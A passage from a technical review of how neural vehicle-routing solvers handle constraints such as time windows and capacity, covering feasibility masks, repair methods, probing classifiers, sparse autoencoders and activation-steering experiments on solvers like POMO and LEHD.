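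Li and colleagues' claim also differs from the ones in this dispute. They looked for a pattern across millions of weights rather than using attention to explain why the solver chose a particular stop. Such a pattern can be evidence even if the weights have no effect on the output. A head computes its weights from the node vectors, so if the weights separate legal from illegal edges after controls for distance and opening times, those vectors must contain information about which trips are possible. This would support the claim that the solver *encodes* the constraint. Testing whether it *uses* the constraint requires changing the solver's inputs or internal vectors and measuring its choices, because use depends on what happens to the head's output afterwards.

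## Feasibility masks and tests of the solver's behaviour

Most neural routing solvers produce routes with no missed time windows, but they would do so even before training, because the feasibility mask removes every stop that would break a constraint.

Bi and colleagues tested four masked solvers on 1,000 instances, each with 50 customers, time windows, backhauls and limits on capacity and route length. None of the four produced an infeasible plan, but their routes were 8.6 to 9.2 per cent longer than those of OR-Tools, a conventional solver.

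### What the mask guarantees

Suppose a vehicle is at stop i at time t and the decoder is considering customer j. On closed routes, the mask removes j if either of these inequalities holds:

t + d_ij + s_j > l_j

max(t + d_ij, e_j) + s_j + d_j0 > T

The first is CaDA's time-window rule. The second removes customers from which the vehicle would return after T, the time by which every vehicle must be back. Only the first applies to open routes.

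In CaDA's data, the return rule never removes a customer that the window rule keeps. It can do so in another common set of test problems, from the solver MVMoE. There the depot closes at 3, service takes 0.2, a window limits when service starts, and some windows stay open almost until the depot closes. For example, a customer 0.5 from the depot might have the window 1.6 to 2.8. A vehicle that arrives at 2.5 can still serve this customer, but would get back to the depot at 3.2. The mask therefore removes the customer on closed routes and keeps it on open ones. As a result, a solver's routes can differ between the closed and open problems because of the mask alone.

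The two rules also ensure that the decoder never gets stuck. After any customer it can select the depot, because the return rule has already checked that trip. From the depot, a new vehicle starts at time 0 with full capacity, and both generators guarantee that it can serve any single customer and return. Even a network with random parameters therefore always completes a feasible plan. Perfect feasibility shows that the solver and its mask together obey the constraint, but it is not evidence that the network encodes or uses that constraint.

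### No gradient for a masked stop

The mask also affects what the network can learn. Let z_j be the decoder's score for stop j, and let m_j be 1 if the mask allows the stop and 0 if it does not. The probability of choosing j is

p_j = m_j exp(z_j) / Σ_k m_k exp(z_k)

Training multiplies the gradient of log p_c, where c is the chosen stop, by the plan's advantage, which is how much better the plan was than average. For an allowed stop j, the gradient with respect to its score is

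∂ log p_c / ∂z_j = 1 − p_j if j is the chosen stop, and −p_j otherwise

The gradient for a masked stop is zero because m_j removes z_j from the formula. The table gives an example with an advantage of 0.1.

| Stop | Score | Probability with mask | Training signal | Probability without mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, chosen | 1 | 0.73 | +0.027 | 0.11 |
| B | 0 | 0.27 | −0.027 | 0.04 |
| C, too late | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |

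Stop C has the highest score, and nothing at this step lowers it. If the mask leaves only one option, the step gives no signal for any score. This happens in the earlier two-customer problem when a vehicle serves customer 2 first.

The score of a masked stop can still change during training, because the same parameters produce the scores at all other steps, but these indirect effects don't necessarily lower it. A good solver may learn to raise a customer's score as the deadline approaches, since this could be the vehicle's last chance to serve that customer. No training signal pushes the score back down once the deadline has passed, so a customer the vehicle has just missed might get a very high score.

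Switching the mask off at test time is therefore a harsh test. If the solver still avoids customers it would reach too late, that is strong evidence that it uses the time windows. A solver that fails may still use them to choose among the stops the mask allows, where training rewarded good timing. Errors also accumulate, because one late visit can put the vehicle in a state that never occurred in training.

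A milder version of the test leaves the mask on and records how much probability the forbidden stops would have received without it. In the table this share is 0.84. Because the mask stays on, the routes stay in states familiar from training, and the researcher can compare the share with an untrained network's. The test is still harsh, though, because training never directly adjusted the scores of forbidden stops.

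### Time windows with a single vehicle

Masks do not guarantee feasible routes in every problem. In the travelling salesman problem with time windows (TSPTW), one vehicle must serve all the customers. If the two-customer problem had only one vehicle, a mask that checks only the next stop would still allow customer 2 first, because both customers can be reached in time from the depot. The vehicle would then reach customer 1 too late, and there would be no second vehicle to serve it. With several vehicles, the same choice only adds 0.2 to the total distance.

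A perfect mask for TSPTW must check whether some order of the remaining customers meets all the windows, which is NP-hard. *Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early response to this difficulty called PIP, which can be added to existing solvers such as POMO, a widely used successor to the Attention Model. PIP has two main parts. During training, the solver minimizes the plan's length plus the total lateness plus the number of late stops. A look-ahead mask also removes a customer if going there would make at least one other unserved customer too late to visit next. In the two-customer problem, this mask removes customer 2 at the first step.

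When trained with only route length in the cost, POMO produced no feasible plans, even for the easiest of three sets of instances. With the lateness penalty, but without look-ahead, 1.75 per cent of its plans for easy instances with 50 customers were infeasible. CaDA also trains on length alone, so without the mask, nothing in its training would discourage late visits.

On the easy instances, a rule that always goes to the customer whose window closes soonest produced only feasible plans, although its tours were more than three times as long as the best ones. A solver could therefore achieve the low rate on these instances by sorting deadlines, without taking travel times into account. On the medium instances, 47.5 per cent of the rule's plans were infeasible, compared with 14.9 per cent for POMO with the penalty. This difference is better evidence that POMO had learned something about which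 sequences of visits are feasible.

The PIP experiments also include a test with the look-ahead mask switched off. On medium instances with 50 customers, the share of infeasible plans rose from 4.53 to 76.92 per cent. The first figure matches PIP's main result, so Bi and colleagues apparently used the same trained solver and removed the mask only at test time. The solver trained with the penalty but never with look-ahead produced infeasible plans in 14.92 per cent of cases.

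Both solvers had the same architecture and lateness penalty, but the one trained with the look-ahead mask did far worse without it than the one trained without it, which fits the gradient argument. The 76.92 per cent figure therefore does not show that the architecture cannot learn the time windows. Testing CaDA with its mask off would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse because CaDA has no lateness penalty.

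### Backtracking and repair

Later methods reduced infeasibility further by letting the solver correct its mistakes. *LMask* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025; a different group from CaDA's designers) lets the decoder undo choices. At each step, it keeps a set of next stops it has not ruled out, which it first builds with a two-step look-ahead. If the set is empty, the decoder goes back one stop, rules out the choice that led there and tries another. After a fixed number of these backward steps, it stops going back and may accept late visits.

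Construct-and-Refine (CaR), from the 2026 paper by Bi and colleagues, repairs complete plans instead. One decoder builds several plans, and a second changes them over 5 to 20 steps, for example by removing a customer and inserting it elsewhere. The two decoders share an encoder and train together with a penalty for violations. When a repair improves a plan, the first decoder also trains to imitate the improved version.

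The table shows infeasibility rates on hard TSPTW instances. The rates from the PIP and LMask papers are the share of all plans that are infeasible, while those in the CaR rows are the share of instances for which the solver found no feasible plan.

| Paper | Solver | 50 customers | 100 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | POMO with penalty | 39.26% | 100% |
| | with look-ahead mask (PIP) | 5.54% | 31.49% |
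| | with learned look-ahead (PIP-D) | 6.76% | 13.18% |
| LMask | PIP | 5.65% | 31.74% |
| | PIP-D | 6.44% | 13.60% |
| | LMask | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CaR | POMO with penalty | 37.27% | 38.22% |
| | PIP | 2.67% | 6.96% |
| | CaR built on PIP, 20 repair steps | 0.00% | 0.02% |

The CaR results for 100 customers are not comparable with the others, because the time windows in that experiment were wider.

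LMask's zero failure rates are weaker evidence about its network than they appear. A proof shows that LMask always returns a feasible plan if one exists, given an unlimited backtracking budget. The same guarantee would hold with an untrained network, although it might need to backtrack far more often. With a limited budget, the network affects the result. On a published benchmark with 20 to 80 customers, LMask failed on 0 to 11 per cent of instances, depending on size, and PIP failed on 5 to 45 per cent.

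These rates show whether a whole system obeys the time windows. To find out how much the network contributes, a researcher could count how often LMask backtracks per instance, or how many of CaR's plans are feasible before repair, and compare the results with an untrained network's.

### Training without the mask

A fairer test of the network also leaves the mask out during training and penalises violations instead. Forbidden stops then have nonzero probabilities, and choosing one lowers the reward, so training directly adjusts their scores.

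Bi and colleagues removed every masking rule except the one against visiting a customer twice. They tested this on the problem with capacity, backhauls, a length limit and time windows, where a strict mask removes more than 60 per cent of the nodes. POMO's gap to OR-Tools fell from 9.17 to 2.31 per cent with 50 customers, and from 7.00 to −1.65 per cent with 100, meaning that its routes were shorter than those of OR-Tools. Bi and colleagues attribute the improvement to a wider search during training, since the masked version converged quickly on worse routes.

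With 50 customers, the solver found no feasible plan for about 2.6 per cent of instances when it ran without the mask. CaR's repair by removing and reinserting stops lowered this to 1.1 per cent. CaR's final figure is 0.00 per cent only because a last pass rebuilds the plans with the mask on, which raised the gap from 0.22 to 0.46 per cent.

The 2.6 per cent is better evidence of what the network has learned than the zero. The solver satisfied four constraints on about 97 per cent of instances when no rule forced it to, which is hard to explain unless its choices depend on the constraints. This supports the claim that it *uses* them, at least on instances like those in training. The test does not separate the four constraints, so it does not show how well the solver handles time windows in particular.

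Leaving out the mask can make results worse. On the basic capacity problem, where the mask is less restrictive, POMO's gap rose from 0.86 to 0.92 per cent without it, although every instance still had a feasible plan.

The same experiment could be run on CaDA by replacing the mask with a penalty and retraining, but the result would apply to the retrained solver. The published plots show attention weights from a solver that always had a mask, and its network may have learned less about forbidden stops than the retrained one would.

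### Decoder attention to infeasible customers

Many solvers apply the mask twice in the decoder. The mask first limits which nodes the decoder's attention can use to build a vector for the current state, and then limits which stop the decoder can choose. Only the second use is necessary to keep routes feasible.

Yu and colleagues tested whether it helps to restrict decoder attention to customers the vehicle can currently serve. They retrained three solvers with attention over all unserved customers, but kept the mask on the final choice. They trained each solver on six problems and tested it on those six and on ten unfamiliar combinations of constraints, using 1,000 instances with 100 customers for each. The table gives optimality gaps in per cent, with restricted attention first and unrestricted attention second.

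| Solver | Time windows | Time windows, open routes | Average, 6 familiar problems | Average, 10 unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTPOMO | 5.31 → 4.98 | 4.41 → 3.93 | 2.86 → 2.70 | 6.23 → 6.55 |
| MVMoE | 4.93 → 4.59 | 3.94 → 3.39 | 2.58 → 2.37 | 5.99 → 5.91 |
| ReLD-MTL | 4.56 → 4.16 | 3.10 → 2.62 | 2.05 → 1.85 | 5.06 → 4.98 |

All three solvers improved on both time-window problems, probably because customers the current vehicle cannot serve still need a visit from another vehicle. If two of them are close to a third customer that is still available, it may be better to leave all three to the next vehicle. A decoder that ignores the first two has less information for that choice.

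This weakens the assumption behind CaDA's time-window plot that a solver which understands time windows should give little attention to illegal edges. Restricted decoder attention gives a customer a weight of exactly zero when the vehicle is at the other end of an illegal edge leading to that customer, but it led to longer routes on familiar time-window problems.

That plot shows encoder attention, so the decoder result does not apply to it directly. The encoder in these solvers could already attend to every node under both settings. More encoder attention to illegal edges might help, hurt or make no difference. But the decoder result does show that low attention to infeasible customers is not always a sign of good planning.

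MTPOMO's worse average on unfamiliar problems suggests that the mask also gives the decoder information about the constraints. When attention is restricted to available nodes, customers with large orders disappear from the decoder's attention if the vehicle is nearly full, for example. With unrestricted attention, the decoder has to infer which nodes are available from the remaining capacity, time and distance. Yu and colleagues suggest that MTPOMO does this poorly for unfamiliar combinations of constraints.

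To address this, they added a module that uses these numbers to rescale and shift the decoder's query. With the module and unrestricted attention, MTPOMO's average on the unfamiliar problems improved to 5.65 per cent. The same two changes reduced CaDA's gap on time-window problems from 3.15 to 2.11 per cent.

The mask can thus act as an input as well as a filter. A solver with restricted attention could respond to time windows because the mask changes which nodes it attends to, even if the encoder's vectors contained no information about the windows. One control is to train a solver with the usual mask but without the windows in its inputs. If its routes were nearly as short as the full solver's, most of the apparent skill with time windows would come from the mask. If they were much longer, the full solver must be using the windows in its inputs. Neither result would show where in the network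 the information is, but probes could test that.

### Tighter and looser constraints

A solver can also handle a constraint well in the range it trained on and poorly elsewhere. Luo and colleagues tested this by varying vehicle capacity. The solvers had trained on problems with 100 customers and a capacity of 50, enough for about ten average orders. The tests used capacities from 10 to 500, with 10,000 instances at each. A vehicle can serve about two customers at a capacity of 10, and often nearly all 100 at a capacity of 500.

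| Solver | Capacity 10 | Capacity 50 | Capacity 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Model | 45.16% | 7.66% | 27.23% |
| POMO | 20.26% | 3.66% | 34.12% |
| BQ | 18.02% | 3.25% | 8.16% |
| LEHD | 36.56% | 4.22% | 6.82% |

All the optimality gaps rose outside the training range, though the mask still kept every vehicle within its capacity. The solvers' ability to plan around the capacity constraint did not generalise.

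Other solvers did much better on the same instances, so the extreme capacities are not simply harder. A version of POMO trained on open routes with a capacity of 10 had a gap of 1.9 per cent on closed routes at that capacity. At a capacity of 500, a version trained on single tours without a capacity limit had a gap of 2.5 per cent. Good plans consist of many short routes when vehicles are small, but with large vehicles the problem is close to finding one tour through all the customers. The standard solvers had apparently learned a strategy suited to routes of about ten stops.

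Time windows gave a similar result. Luo and colleagues varied a coefficient that is close to 0 for very tight windows, 1 for the usual ones and 3 for loose ones. POMO's gap was 14.95 per cent at 0.2, 11.39 per cent at 1 and 33.56 per cent at 3. The gap was largest on loose windows, where the constraint rules out the fewest routes. A solver whose only fault was failing to avoid customers it would reach late would probably do worst on tight windows.

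Training on a mixture of window widths improved POMO at every tested value except 1. Training an LEHD-based solver on mixed capacities lowered its average gap over seven capacities from 10.78 to 2.41 per cent, but raised the gap at capacity 50 from 3.72 to 4.51 per cent. The failures therefore seem to come mainly from the narrow training data, and a solver that performs poorly outside its training range may still take the constraint into account within it.

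When the mask cannot guarantee feasibility, a change in window tightness between training and testing can also affect how often the solver obeys the constraints. Bi and colleagues tested solvers on single-vehicle problems with 100 customers and tight windows. PIP found no feasible plan for 4.62 per cent of instances after training on tight windows and 31.37 per cent after training on loose ones. CaR, trained on loose windows, failed on 3.52 per cent. PIP's optimality gap was smaller after training on loose windows, at 0.03 per cent instead of 0.26 per cent, but the gap counts only instances with a feasible plan, so a solver can lower its average gap by failing on the harder instances.

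CaDA's time windows are all nearly the same length, so its results cover only one level of tightness. Testing the released model on instances with wider windows would show whether its planning generalises to them. Repeating the attention plot on those wider-window instances would show whether attention still varies with slack in the same way when the routes get worse. If it did, the attention pattern would be a poor indicator of how well the solver plans around time windows.

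## Probes for constraint information in the solver's representations

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a frozen network's internal vectors. If it succeeds on new instances, the solver *encodes* that quantity, which testing the solver's routes does not show. Attention heads compute their weights from the same vectors, so a probe can find information that doesn't appear in any attention map.

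### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a solver's vectors contain the distance between two customers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained solver on thousands of instances without changing its parameters, and save each node's vector h_i after a chosen layer.
2. Select pairs of nodes and calculate the target y_ij, here the distance, directly from the instance data.
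3. Find the weights w and w' and the constant b that bring the prediction ŷ_ij = w·h_i + w'·h_j + b closest to the target.
4. Measure the error on instances that played no part in step 3.

For a numerical target, the usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For a yes-or-no target, the score is often the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, which is 0.5 for guessing. The target can also be the solver's own future choice, as in Askari and colleagues' look-ahead probes, which they followed with steering experiments.

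The prediction in step 3 adds up one number per node, which limits the relations the probe can detect. Suppose one route contains customers 1 and 2, and another contains 3 and 4. The probe must give customer 2 a higher number than customer 4 to rank the pair (1, 2) above (1, 4), but it must do the opposite to rank (3, 4) above (3, 2). Researchers therefore often give the probe a third input, h_i ⊙ h_j, the entry-by-entry product of the two vectors.

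A probe can score highly even if the network did not learn the quantity in training, because the network may have copied it from the input. Researchers should therefore fit the same probe to the raw inputs. They should also fit it to untrained networks, because *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that probes can extract significant information from random features.

A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading information already in the vectors. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by giving every word a random label, which a probe can predict only by memorising. On a grammar task, a linear probe was right 97.2 per cent of the time with the real labels and 71.2 per cent with the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its high accuracy on the real labels is much weaker evidence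 about what the vectors contain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents the difference between the two accuracies as a check on probes.

Random labels expose memorising in language probes because the same words recur in the test data. They are less useful for routing because randomly placed customers do not recur. The greater risk is that a powerful probe calculates the target itself from inputs copied into the solver's representations. For example, a small neural network could approximate slack from two customers' locations, windows and service times, even if the solver had never combined them.

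### Distance and short-sighted choices

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to the Attention Model, POMO and LEHD in *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*. For single tours without constraints, they probed for the distance between two nodes and for whether a move belongs to the optimal tour or is the short-sighted choice of the nearest node. The table gives scores for tours of 20 nodes, first without and then with the product term.

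| Vectors | Distance (R²) | Optimal or short-sighted (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| before any attention layer | 0.00 → 0.71 | 0.49 → 0.52 |
| Attention Model, last encoder layer | 0.25 → 0.93 | 0.76 → 0.83 |
| POMO, last encoder layer | 0.20 → 0.79 | 0.76 → 0.86 |
| LEHD, last decoder layer | 0.94 → 0.94 | 0.86 → 0.86 |

The first row is a raw-input control, because its vectors are only a linear transformation of the coordinates. With products, this control already explains 71 per cent of the variation in distance, so POMO's 0.79 is a small gain. The scores for recognising optimal moves are better evidence of learning, since the control stays close to 0.5 and distance alone gives 0.64.

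Without products, the 0.76 for the Attention Model and POMO must come from properties of single nodes rather than from how well two nodes fit together. For example, isolated nodes may more often be the better choice. LEHD recomputes its vectors at every step, so a candidate's vector can already reflect where the vehicle is.

The Attention Model and POMO improved quickly on this target during training, which suggests that they learned the information. LEHD reached its best score at the start of training. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as early learning, but an untrained LEHD might also score well.

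They also tested whether LEHD's choices depend on the entries that the probes weighted most. On tours of 100 nodes, keeping only two of the 128 entries in its final vectors raised the optimality gap from 0.57 to 0.65 per cent. Setting those two entries to zero raised it to 60.43 per cent. LEHD uses these entries, but any information that affects its choice has to pass through the final vectors, which come directly before the output. The result therefore does not show which quantity in the two entries matters.

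### Two probes for vehicle capacity

For the capacity constraint, Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the vectors of two customers contain the sum of their demands. They then tested whether the vectors show that two customers share a route in a near-optimal plan from a conventional solver. The table gives results for 100 customers.

| Vectors | Sum of demands (R²), both vectors | Sum of demands (R²), product only | Same route (AUC), both vectors | Same route (AUC), with product added |
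|---|---|---|---|---|
| before any attention layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Attention Model, last encoder layer | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| POMO, last encoder layer | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| LEHD, last decoder layer | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The demand probe is clearly reading copied input. Each customer's demand is a raw input, so a probe can recover the sum perfectly before the solver does any processing. High scores in later layers show only that the solver retains this information.

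POMO's low score for the product does not show that it depends on its mask. Zhang and colleagues use the product because decoders compare vectors by multiplying them. They suggest that solvers with low scores may no longer represent whether demand exceeds capacity, and may rely on the mask instead. But to check capacity, a decoder has to compare one candidate's demand with the space left in the vehicle. It does not need the sum of two customers' demands, and a probe can still recover that sum from POMO's separate vectors with an R² of 0.87.

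The same-route probe is better evidence, because the inputs don't include which customers share a route. Distance alone gives an AUC close to 0.5, so the probe is not just detecting customers who are close together. For the Attention Model with products, the score rises from 0.58 before the attention layers to 0.93 after them. Running the probe on an untrained copy would show how much of this rise comes from training.

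The Attention Model had the best same-route scores, but it does not produce the best routes of the three solvers on this problem. It may encode which customers share a route without making full use of that information, or the other solvers may encode the same information in a form that a linear probe does not detect.

### Precedence in job-shop scheduling

Zhang and colleagues also probed a solver for job-shop scheduling, in which each job consists of operations that must follow a fixed order. The probe distinguished pairs of operations in the right order from pairs in the wrong order with an AUC of 1. When the pairs in both classes were in the right order, the AUC fell to 0.5.

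This control rules out a probe that can separate any two sets of pairs, but the probe could still be reading information copied from the input, because the order of operations is part of the problem description. Time windows raise the same difficulty, because a probe could identify most legal edges in CaDA's data by comparing two opening times.

### Probing compared with plotting

Zhang and colleagues argue that probing explains more than visualisation, gradients or switching off neurons. Gradients, for instance, show which inputs affect the output, but not whether or where the hidden vectors contain a piece of knowledge. A probe tests each layer for a specific quantity, and its score on new instances can be used to compare solvers.

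Attention analysis and probing overlap. Belinkov describes studies that predict linguistic properties directly from attention weights, and treats these studies as probes with no trained parameters. Li and colleagues' time-window plot could become such a probe if a researcher calculated the AUC of A_ij for separating legal from illegal edges. This probe would have the advantage that it cannot learn the task itself, but it would still need the controls for distance and opening times.

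### Constraint families with a strict and a lenient mask

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) comes closest to testing what CaDA's plots are meant to show. The study covers problems with any mix of capacity, time windows, length limits, backhauls and open routes. It combines three encoders with two decoders. The encoders are ATT, a transformer; UniMP, a graph network; and UniMPMoE, a version of UniMP with several specialised sub-networks. The hard-mask decoder removes every infeasible stop. The recourse decoder removes only customers already visited, and infeasible choices reduce its reward during training.

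| Encoder | Decoder | Active constraints (macro-F1) | Open routes (F1) | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATT | hard mask | 0.23 | 0.48 | 1.82% |
| ATT | recourse | 0.22 | 0.50 | 2.87% |
| UniMP | hard mask | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.54% |
| UniMP | recourse | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.91% |
| UniMPMoE | hard mask | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.39% |
| UniMPMoE | recourse | 0.43 | 0.99 | 2.78% |

The F1 scores measure how well a probe can identify an instance's constraints from the encoder's vectors. They are higher for the graph encoders, and recourse training raises them further. But the active constraints are part of the input, so a high score shows that the encoder preserves this information, not that it computes what the constraints imply.

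The node and edge probes have targets that are harder to copy. Macro-F1 for a customer's role in the plan was 0.62 to 0.64 with the graph encoders and 0.57 to 0.59 with ATT. AUC for whether two customers share a route was 0.90 to 0.92 with all encoders, and ATT did as well as the others or slightly better. Afifi compares trained solvers with random ones when testing explanations of the decoder's choices, but not for these probes.

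The results for time windows are harder to interpret, and there is no separate probe score for them. Afifi looked for constraints in the principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. Afifi writes in the text that information about time windows is spread across several components, but a figure caption lists a correlation of about 0.98 between time windows and the graph encoders' first component. The caption also lists a correlation of −1.00 between open routes and ATT's first component. This is hard to reconcile with ATT's low open-route score, since a linear probe could read that component.

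Estimates of what drives the decoder's choices also differ by method. For ATT, one gradient-based method attributes more than 40 per cent of the influence to time windows, while plain gradients attribute about 60 per cent to capacity and demand. Perturbing the stops that each method highlighted changed the solver's choice about equally often, so this test does not favour either method.

Afifi then moved the encoder's vectors along the directions associated with each concept and checked whether the concept changed as predicted. The check always succeeded when counted by concept, but in 48 to 59 per cent of cases when counted by direction. Guessing whether a concept will rise or fall would be right about half the time. Because the check measures changes in the concept rather than in the solver's choice of next stop, even perfect success would not show that the solver uses the constraint.

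Afifi also searched for small input changes, such as a later closing time, that would make an infeasible alternative feasible. The search succeeded at 3 to 6 per cent of steps with the recourse solvers and never with the hard-mask ones. It still never succeeded with the hard-mask solvers when Afifi widened it to all unvisited customers, because the best alternative was almost always feasible already. Afifi concludes that only recourse training leads a solver to represent infeasibility in a useful way. But if the alternatives were ranked by scores from before the mask was applied, the result could equally mean that the hard-mask solvers already rank feasible customers above infeasible ones. The recourse decoder also receives the current time slack as an input, so the mask may not be the only cause of the difference.

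### Features without labels chosen in advance

A probe detects only the information a researcher chooses to test for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025) instead used a sparse autoencoder, which needs no predefined target. It learns to reconstruct each vector as a combination of a few features from a larger learned set. They applied it to the final encoder vectors of a solver for single tours of 100 nodes, using four times as many features as each vector had entries and allowing at most a tenth of the features to be active at once.

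Some features responded to nodes on the outer boundary, some to dense clusters, and some to nodes on one side of a dividing line. Narad and colleagues call their analysis primarily correlational because they did not test whether the features affect the solver's choices. They also chose the autoencoder's settings partly by how interpretable the features looked, so it is less surprising that many were interpretable.

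An untrained solver would be a useful control here too, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated measures of interpretability do not separate trained from random transformers. Sparse autoencoders have a further limitation for time windows. Each feature describes a single node, so an autoencoder might find "opens late" but would not directly find slack, which is a property of a pair of nodes.

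### Separating learned content from copied input

In *Beyond Solving*, Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2026) used probes to answer practical questions, such as which stop to drop to shorten a tour the most. They obtained the correct answers by removing each stop in turn and re-solving the problem. Their raw-input control received coordinates, the nearest distances and summaries of travel costs. The table shows how often the best stop was among a probe's top five.

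| Input to the probe | 100 stops | 500 stops |
|---|---|---|
| raw inputs | 30.9% | 34.1% |
| solver's vectors | 69.8% | 25.0% |
| both | 69.6% | 32.9% |

With 100 stops, the solver's vectors were far more useful than the raw inputs, and adding the raw inputs to them did not help. With 500 stops, the raw inputs did better than the vectors. Random guesses succeed about 1 per cent of the time, so 25.0 per cent would have looked impressive without the control.

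However, some of the gain with 100 stops may not be learned, because the solver received the full table of travel costs while the control received only summaries of it. An untrained solver with the full table would make a fairer comparison. Narad and colleagues provide related evidence of learning. They found that probes on the 100-stop solver's vectors improved as the solver improved during reinforcement learning, but they did not test problems with time windows.

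### A proposal for a slack probe

No published study appears to have probed a routing solver for slack. Such a probe would be informative because, as Qin and Wang (2026) point out in *LINC*, standard solvers do not receive slack as an input and have to infer it. When Qin and Wang supplied slack, waiting time and similar quantities to the decoder, the gap on the Solomon benchmark was 7.3 per cent, compared with 13.8 per cent for the best earlier neural solver. This suggests that solvers do not infer all these quantities well, though it does not isolate the effect of slack.

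The obvious version of the probe would predict P_ij, or its sign, from the vectors of customers i and j. A high score would mean little. Apart from the distance d_ij, slack is a sum of closing, opening and service times, all of which are raw inputs. By a rough calculation for CaDA's data, the difference between two opening times has a variance of about 1.75, and distance has a variance of about 0.06. A linear probe on the raw inputs would miss only the distance, so its R² would be about

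1 − 0.06 / (1.75 + 0.06) ≈ 0.97

Predicting the sign is no harder. Ranking pairs by the difference in opening times alone would give an AUC of about 0.99.

A better test would use only pairs in which j opens 0.6 to 0.7 time units after i. An average instance has about 60 of these. Whether an edge in this group is legal depends mainly on distance. The customers can be at most about 0.5 apart under CaDA's rule that service must finish by l_j, or about 0.68 if service only has to start by then. Opening times therefore help little, and a linear probe on the raw inputs would have an AUC only slightly above 0.5. The probe on the solver's vectors would need the product term to capture distance. The raw-input and untrained controls would need it too, because products of coordinates reveal much of the distance.

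A successful probe could still be combining distance and opening times that the vectors contain separately. A copy of CaDA that receives the time windows as inputs but trains with a mask that does not enforce them could serve as another control. Belinkov describes similar experiments, in which probes recovered a property from networks that did not need it for their training task. If slack is just as readable from this copy of CaDA, the probe is probably combining preserved inputs. If slack is much easier to read from the normal solver, training with time windows has changed what the vectors encode.

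A decoder probe could use the vehicle's actual time instead of the earliest possible time. Qin and Wang define slack at each step as the time left in the window when service starts, after any wait. In CaDA's data, this slack cannot exceed 0.20 for a legal move, and it equals the window length, a raw input, whenever the vehicle arrives early. The probe is therefore informative only when the vehicle arrives after the window opens, because the solver then has to combine the current time with the distance.

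## Interventions on the solver's inputs and internal states

To test whether a solver uses the information that a probe finds, a researcher changes the solver's input or internal state and checks whether its decision changes. One common method, activation patching, replaces some internal vectors with substitutes while the rest of the network runs as usual. The effect is

effect = M(original vectors) − M(substitute vectors)

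where M is a number that describes the decision, such as the score of one stop minus the score of another. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the substitutes usually come from a run on an altered input, though some researchers use zeros or averages. If the two sets of vectors differ only because customer 2 closes later in one of the inputs, a nonzero effect shows that the solver *uses* customer 2's closing time.

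### Look-ahead in LEHD

Like Li and colleagues, Askari and colleagues began with an attention map, but they followed it with probes and interventions. They studied the Attention Model, POMO and LEHD on single-tour problems and on the basic routing problem with vehicle capacities, without time windows.

At each step, LEHD receives the start node, the current node and the unvisited nodes. The map showed how much the current node attended to each unvisited one. Much of the attention went to the next stop and several later stops on LEHD's route, especially in the deeper decoder layers. This could mean that LEHD plans ahead, but upcoming stops also tend to be close, so a head that attends to nearby nodes could produce a similar map.

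Askari and colleagues then trained linear probes to identify the stop LEHD would choose a given number of steps later. The table shows the accuracy of the probe on the fifth of six decoder layers for tours of 100 nodes.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all decisions | 95.6% | 86.0% | 58.1% | 32.9% | 22.4% |
| next stop is not the nearest node | 83.4% | 68.4% | 39.4% | 30.1% | 19.7% |

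On tours of 500 nodes, the two-step accuracy was 78 per cent. For the Attention Model and POMO, accuracy fell sharply after the first step. The second row of the table only partly controls for distance. If LEHD skips the nearest node, that node is a natural choice for the following stop, so a probe that detects only nearness could still do fairly well two steps ahead.

The steering experiment tested whether LEHD uses this information. Let a be LEHD's preferred next stop and a′ its second choice. Askari and colleagues forced the solver to go to a′, let it continue, and noted the stops it chose two to five steps ahead. They then returned to the original decision and changed the vectors r of those later stops:

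r′ = r + α · w / ‖w‖²

Here w is the probe's weight vector. The change raises the probe's score for the node by exactly α, which was 5 in the main experiment. The vectors of a and a′ did not change.

Steering moved LEHD's preference towards a′. Random changes of the same size had little effect, as did changes to stops further in the future. The result was similar on the capacity problem with 100 customers. The experiment measured the gap between the scores of a and a′, so a shift does not always change the chosen stop. If the scores go from 3.0 and 2.0 to 2.6 and 2.4, the gap narrows by 0.8 but LEHD still chooses a.

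In a second experiment, Askari and colleagues changed the input instead, moving the later stops on the a′ branch closer together, which shortens that branch. LEHD's preference again shifted towards a′, while moving the stops apart or in random directions had no meaningful effect. The effect on POMO was much smaller.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that LEHD's choice depends on later stops, but they do not show that the attention weights in the original map carry the information. A change in one node's vector can reach another node only through attention, but it could reach a′ directly through a′'s own attention to the later stops, and the map shows only the current node's attention. Testing the map would require blocking the weights it shows.

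### Replacing the start node

In another experiment, Askari and colleagues replaced the start node's vector with that of a node already on the route. They compared the order of the remaining stops before and after the change. The table gives the longest sequence of stops common to both orders, as a share of the whole, and the same measure with the original order reversed. The angle is between the old and new start nodes, as seen from the current node.

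| Angle | LEHD, same order | LEHD, reversed | POMO, same order | POMO, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 90° to 120° | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 150° to 180° | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

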